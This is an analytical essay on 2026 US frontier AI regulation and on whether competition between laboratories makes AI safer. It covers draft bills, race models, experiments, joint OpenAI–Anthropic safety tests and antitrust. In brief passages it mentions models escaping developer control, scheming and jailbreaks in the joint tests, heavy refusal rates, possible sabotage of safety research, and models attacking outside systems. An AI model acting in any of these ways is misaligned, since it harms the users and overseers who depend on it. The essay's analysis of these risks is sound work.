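Amodei's November proposals were much stronger than a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress that autumn. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft as letting the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

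In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had released as a draft in June and introduced in July. Both bills required outside evaluators and would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what made a model safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

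The court would also have had to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good rules on company security and ways to deal with containment failures and automated research.

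An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer answer from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on preemption to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He defended the damage thresholds as copied from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

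Cimino also argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Anthropic had good grounds to want a court involved after the government shut down Fable 5 in June without publishing its reasons. But if disaster must be imminent before a court can act, the evidence could arrive too late. Mowshowitz wanted the government to take down a dangerous model first and let the developer challenge the decision quickly afterward. He noted that the government would probably see inside a laboratory only through an evaluator the laboratory had chosen.

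In his November essay, Amodei seems to back away from much of the October draft. He wanted federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, and according to Parekh, his plan would let an agency stop a training run even without an imminent danger. He still asked for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. It is unclear whether the criticism changed Anthropic's mind or the draft was always a compromise, as Cimino's explanation suggests. The draft shows what Anthropic was willing to offer Congress before the public saw it.

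### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks criticized Anthropic's draft for covering too many companies. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and he warned in October that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He discussed the threshold again on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his estimate that leading models are trained with roughly 10^27 operations.

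Sacks's figure for a leading model was 10^27, so the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft would cover developers using a hundredth of that computing power. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, ten times the draft's. Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sold a single family of models, while companies that build many small custom models could not.

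Sacks has a point about the number, because a model with a hundredth of the frontier's computing power is not a frontier model in the usual sense, and a fixed threshold will cover more start-ups as computing gets cheaper. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power, so a model near 10^25 may eventually do what only the largest can do now. VandeHei and Allen added that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. A threshold based on both computing power and revenue would answer much of the complaint about start-ups and fit the exemptions Amodei described in August.

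Bullock's prediction that audits would be cheap and undemanding also weakens the claim that compliance would overwhelm small companies. The two criticisms describe different kinds of regulatory capture. Sacks feared that Anthropic would burden its competitors, while the safety advocates feared that it would protect itself from the government. The draft's rules on blocking models support the advocates' concern more than Sacks's. Cimino replied mainly to the advocates, and Amodei had already rejected the general charge of capture in his August exchange with Sacks.

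### Outside evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors and embedded evaluators need employees who are willing to tell them about problems. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

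The three researchers disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had worked with after the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

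Neither account is enough to settle what happened. OpenAI conducted its own investigation, so outsiders have to take its word for the findings. A company that gives outsiders access still needs to protect security details and trade secrets, and an employee could break reasonable rules while trying to help an evaluator. But if the rules are vague, or a company enforces them harshly, other employees may decide it is safer to tell evaluators very little. The dismissals came less than a month after Altman welcomed the idea of independent auditors. They strengthen the case for Amodei's proposal to put evaluators' access into law, though such a law would also need to state what employees may tell evaluators without losing their jobs.

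### Federal bills pending in December

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
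- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

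Judging by Amodei's November principles, Anthropic's stance is closest to the SAFE AI Act. He wants embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of progress and a government that can stop a model, and he accepts stronger state laws in most areas. He might object to the draft's liability rule, because he wants liability to depend on fault, and a careful developer can still build a model that does something unintended. The MONITOR Act also fits his call for mandatory testing backed by a power to block releases. He would presumably want the FRONTIER Act to go further.

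OpenAI's published positions fit the bills less well. It supports federal evaluations, but its June blueprint would limit the testers to an advisory role and have Congress override state laws on frontier risks. During the GPT-5.6 review, OpenAI objected to making government approval of customers a lasting practice, so the MONITOR Act would probably be the hardest of the three for it to accept. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth come closer to what Altman and Brockman proposed in November, though neither asked the government to impose such limits.

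According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also supports three measures on chip exports (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) that their backers hope to include in the annual defense bill. He thinks tighter controls on China would let American companies slow down under domestic limits without losing their lead.

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and any bill the current Congress has not passed will have to be reintroduced. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto new AI regulation, so supporters would need enough Republican votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful. She thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might work with Democrats on AI safety.

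## Does competition between laboratories make AI safer?

Until Congress passes one of these bills, the safety of frontier AI depends largely on how competition affects the companies that build it. Amodei hopes for a race to the top, in which good safety practices help a company attract staff and customers, and its rivals copy those practices. The opposite fear is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts some of its safety work to save time and avoid falling behind.

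The disagreement is about how a safety measure changes a company's position against its rivals. Competition will lead to more testing if an extra month of it attracts enough staff and customers to make up for the delay, and to less testing if it doesn't. The effect can differ between safety measures, so a company might copy a rival's published safety policy and cut its own testing in the same year.

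The two hypotheses still predict different things. In a race to the top, when one laboratory adopts a burdensome safety practice, the others should soon adopt it without a law requiring them to, and all of them should keep it as competition intensifies. In a race to the bottom, companies should shorten testing when a rival is close, launch at around the same time as each other, and weaken promises that their rivals have not made.

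### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of the race to the bottom. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, and failure is a disaster for everyone.

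A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by dropping its safety just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If the other team lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to cut its safety as long as s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ d/e. The leader therefore chooses the smaller of 1 and d/e.

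With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The trailing team gains nothing by undercutting that level, because winning would be worth at most 0.2 and standing aside is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth more to the trailing team than the 0.3 it could expect from standing aside, so the leader cannot be that careful without being undercut.

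A smaller lead makes disaster much more likely. With a lead of 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%, while a lead of 0.5 would allow full safety. Less enmity also lowers the risk, and more teams raise it. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity stays at 0.5, the paper's formulas give an average disaster risk of 42% for two teams and 67% for five.

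Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. If neither team knew its own capability or its rival's, both would take full precautions. If each knew only its own, the average risk would be 56%. A team that knows how close its rival is can tell how much safety it has to give up to win. This seems to count against proposals such as OpenAI's that companies publish how well their base models predict text.

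The model cannot be used to test Amodei's claim, because it assumes that safety can only set a team back. In his account, safety would also attract recruits and customers, who would help the team make up some of the lost ground. The model also has a single race with a single prize, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing competing AI models since 2023.

### When rivals can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each is tempted not to be. All three then worked at OpenAI. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

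- each company trusts the others to cooperate;
- all of them gain a lot if everyone does;
- a company that cooperates alone loses little;
- a company that takes advantage of the others gains little;
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

An example with invented payoffs illustrates how these conditions interact. Suppose two companies get 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 10p from being careful and 8p + 4(1 − p) from being careless, so being careful is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. If inspectors caught carelessness early enough to reduce the 8 to 6, p would only need to be above one-half. But if a careless company got 12 when its rival was careful, being careless would be the better choice whatever the value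 of p.

OpenAI made the same argument in its own post, which suggested that companies could build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to a high standard and working together on safety benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have had little trust in each other. Their leaders parted on bad terms, and as recently as April an OpenAI executive told staff that Anthropic wanted a small elite to control AI.

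Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. They also compared two industries that regulate themselves. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's safety program, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties. The White House accord that the AI companies signed in September is closer to the chemical program, since no regulator oversees it.

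### Models from 2025 and 2026

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, but more slowly than AI does when a firm develops it at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and would end both firms' profits. Unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, the firms can watch each other and change speed at any time.

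If racing is not very dangerous, both firms race. If it is dangerous enough, pacing is a stable outcome and constant racing is not. Between these two levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The boundaries depend on the rate α at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, the rate β at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and the speed g of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

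Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with a hazard of 0.9. Suppose a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then starts racing again. If the rival never slows, the firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the firm race, even though both firms would earn more if they both paced. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

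Information has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model to the one it has in the older model. A firm that can hide its newest AI systems for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating on a slowdown more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress earlier. Their model seems closer to the present situation, because companies release many AI systems and can respond to one another. The older model would become more relevant if AI-driven research let a company get so far ahead that its rivals had no time to react.

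*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It assumes that competitors find coming second intolerable, and concludes that they will deploy AI early however large the shared catastrophe might be. Fudenberg and Koh's firms slow down when the danger is great enough, because they would lose profit by falling behind but would lose everything in a disaster. Whether fear of disaster slows a race depends heavily on how bad competitors think a disaster would be compared with a rival's victory.

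In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tried to quantify what one company's restraint can achieve. In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power between customers, safety and research that makes models more capable. All three share the risk of catastrophe, but only one will win a commercial prize, and getting there early improves its odds. The common rule in the table has every laboratory spend the same share of its computing power on capability research, chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

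| What the laboratories do | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One almost stops and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All follow a rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |
| All race but raise safety's share from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |

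One laboratory acting alone achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat in this case, but if the prize were smaller, they could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. The last row is Gan's rough guide to what the White House accord could achieve. The accord requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

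Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. The numbers therefore illustrate an argument rather than estimate the real danger. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest for the prize explains less of the difference.

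Gan also found that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Anthropic has instead redacted information that might help competitors speed up, which is reasonable for a company in a race but preserves the reward for getting ahead.

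A slower pace also helps whoever wins the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers race, researchers have less time with the systems at each level of capability, so they will have made less progress on safety by the time the more dangerous systems exist.

### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple racing game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum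 of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their behavior. The data supported neither prediction. Players made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

A further, unplanned analysis found that players responded to each other. In the fullest statistical models, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who had fallen behind took more risks, while those in front tended to take fewer.

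This fits the idea of a race to the bottom. It also gives some support to the idea that a good example spreads, since players were more likely to switch to safe development when their opponent had played safe. But the findings need to be checked in a study designed to test them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people who never joined the race.

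*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models in the same game, in pairs and in larger groups. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, so simulations with language models are a poor substitute for studying how people compete.

### Evidence for a race to the top

Amodei describes several ways one company can improve another. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them, and published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. His most concrete example is recruits who turn down other companies and tell them why. He writes that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that a company does not have to be in the lead for any of this to work, although it helps. He also accepts that commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom is "very real".

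His evidence about recruits is an insider's recollection, and a rival may become interested in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce and many care about safety. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. His departure gave OpenAI a reason to treat its safety researchers better, but it also removed one of the people best placed to argue for caution inside the company.

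Customers put less pressure on laboratories to make AI safe because, as Askell and colleagues warned in 2019, they cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is. They can see when a model refuses a request or interrupts a task, and by September 2026 Claude's customers had asked for fewer of both. Competition for customers probably rewards reliability and good security, but someone buying a coding assistant cannot check whether its developer would notice if a model sabotaged safety research.

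Safety frameworks are the best example of laboratories copying each other. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and by then METR had released a new edition of its comparison of their common elements.

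Anthropic was the first to publish a safety policy of this kind, but METR's researchers had helped develop the idea. Britain asked leading laboratories to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced that October that it was working on one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's example may have shown that such a policy was practical, but the later companies were also keeping a promise to governments.

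Companies also copied each other in weakening their safety commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's 2026 policy both made some safeguards depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic had introduced a version of that exception in 2024. Some good ideas came from OpenAI, which started its access program for vetted security professionals eight months before Anthropic offered them several levels of access.

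### The 2025 joint tests

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models so they would not interfere with the tests. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

OpenAI looked at four kinds of behavior:

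| Test | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Following a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Claude did best overall, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario it matched o3 after a correction for grading errors |
| Avoiding invented facts | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more answers |
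| Avoiding deceptive scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models it tested and rated o3 the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

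The results do not give a reliable ranking. OpenAI had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models and then replayed them on Claude, which may have different weaknesses. Each company also knew its own models better. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the science of testing alignment was "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

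The exercise shows that direct competitors can cooperate on safety and publish unflattering results about their own products. But Askell and colleagues would expect this kind of cooperation to be easy, because neither company had much to lose. The models were already on sale, neither company had to delay anything, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out in August. Joint evaluation before release would be a much harder test of the race to the top, because a bad result could then delay a launch.

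### Evidence for a race to the bottom

The most direct evidence is about testing at OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to test new models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one recalled that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it works best for dangers that testers already know how to look for.

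A year earlier, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet its launch date. Some staff felt the company had failed to follow its new safety process properly, but OpenAI denied cutting corners. It announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

Other launches have coincided too. Anthropic put Claude on sale on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and released Claude Opus 4.1 on the same day as OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025. Shared dates alone are weak evidence that competition speeds up releases, because a company can hold a finished model until the best moment for publicity. The launch of ChatGPT is better evidence, because OpenAI reportedly moved it forward after hearing rumors of Anthropic's chatbot.

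Anthropic's quick release of Fable 5 suggests that it is under similar pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for the company to let its values govern its actions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the 2024 resignations from OpenAI's safety teams as evidence that laboratories were trading safety for speed. Departing staff know things that outsiders don't, but they are not a random sample of employees, because people who are satisfied with a company's safety work rarely write public letters about it. The resignations show that several informed people believed laboratories were making this trade, which is a good reason to look for records of how long each test took and what the company dropped.

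The pauses of 2026 are evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Each company stopped some training while the other was close behind, and investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. But both companies had first seen their models attack other organizations' systems, so they may have learned how damaging another accident would be rather than the value of following a rival's example.

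### Independent safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including three Chinese developers, got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D on preparing for existential risk.

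In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The change in grades between editions is roughly what one would expect if rivals were catching up with Anthropic's practices. But the institute also revised its indicators between editions, and experts might reasonably disagree by more than a third of a grade.

The index measures mainly what companies publish and promise. It can show whether a company has a whistleblowing policy, but not whether employees trust it or whether a model's safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. A company can improve its grade by disclosing more without making its models safer. The December edition is a poor guide to either company today because it came out before Mythos Preview, the attack on Hugging Face and most of the policy changes of 2026.

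### Why the record cannot settle the cause

Researchers cannot directly observe how competition affects safety, because there is no otherwise identical OpenAI that never had Anthropic as a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic are also not independent cases, because several of Anthropic's founders helped shape OpenAI's approach to safety before they left.

Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of competition. Models became more dangerous, governments started asking questions, and both companies grew from small laboratories into some of the world's most valuable businesses. A better safety policy in 2026 could be a response to a rival, a law, an accident or the plan to sell shares. Both companies were exposed to nearly all of these, so comparing them doesn't separate the causes.

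Adding Google, Meta and others to the comparison helps less than it seems to, because they compete in the same market and watch the same rivals. More detailed records would help more. If companies disclosed how many days they spent testing each model, researchers could check whether testing time fell when a rival was about to launch. Researchers could also compare practices that customers and recruits can see with those that only employees can. If the visible practices improved while the hidden ones got worse, both hypotheses would be partly right.

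The existing evidence fits that mixed result fairly well. More companies now publish frameworks and model reports, while reports of corner-cutting mostly concern the time and care spent on testing, which outsiders cannot see. But companies have a reason to publicize their frameworks and model reports and to hide corner-cutting, so the evidence might look the same even if competition had caused neither.

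### Whether a careful competitor speeds up the race

A laboratory has to compete to set an example, and the models suggest that competing increases the risk. In Gan's baseline, going from two racing laboratories to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a careful newcomer that catches up with the leader reduces the margin that had allowed the leader to be careful. Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's influence has been worth it.

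Both models leave out that influence and treat an extra competitor only as added pressure, so they can't be used to show that he is wrong. How much pressure Anthropic added also depends on who would otherwise have been in its place. Its arrival would have changed OpenAI's lead very little if Google had been equally close behind, but would have made the race closer if nobody had been. The story of ChatGPT's launch suggests that Anthropic did make the race closer at least once.

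Some competitors may not follow a good example. Google signed the White House accord along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and has a safety framework. But in March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation.

Amodei's mechanism mostly does not apply to Chinese laboratories. They recruit from a largely separate pool of researchers, and many of their users download open models without ever contacting the developer. None of the twelve companies with a published safety framework in December 2025 was Chinese, and no Chinese company signed the accord. Ideas still spread between the countries, however. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published its own risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI.

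Restraint can still be useful when a competitor does not take part, because a company with a lead of several months can use some of that time for safety work. This is why Amodei combines pacing AI development in the United States with tighter controls on chip exports to China. But Kimi K3 came close to the best American models within weeks of their release, and a smaller lead leaves less time for safety work.

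### Antitrust law

If one company's restraint achieves little, the companies could slow down together. American antitrust law makes that risky because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought they could start without one.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives can publicly endorse the same idea without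 making one, although courts can infer an agreement from other evidence.

The economic case for an exception is that competition does not always serve the public. Askell and colleagues compared a price war, which hurts companies but helps their customers, with pollution, which competition can make worse for everyone. Antitrust law exists to protect rivalry of the price-war kind. A race that leads companies to skimp on safety is more like pollution, because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

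Courts have been wary of the argument that competition reduces safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. An agreement among AI companies to develop models more slowly could face the same objection, since customers would have to wait longer for better products.

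Cooperation on safety methods is much easier to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that laboratories coordinate their safety research to avoid a race to the bottom, which would not require them to limit what they sell. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. The White House accord mostly involves this kind of cooperation, though the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the companies' regular meetings might still raise antitrust concerns. However, the cooperation that the law tolerates most easily does the least to slow the race in Gan's model.

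In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A badly written exemption could let the largest laboratories keep out smaller ones or agree on prices in the name of safety. Guidance could clarify which kinds of cooperation are acceptable, such as sharing jailbreaks or testing one another's models, but it would not stop customers from suing over an agreement to slow development.

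A federal law that limited the pace of AI development would avoid most of this difficulty. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without violating antitrust rules, and obeying it would not amount to conspiring with competitors.
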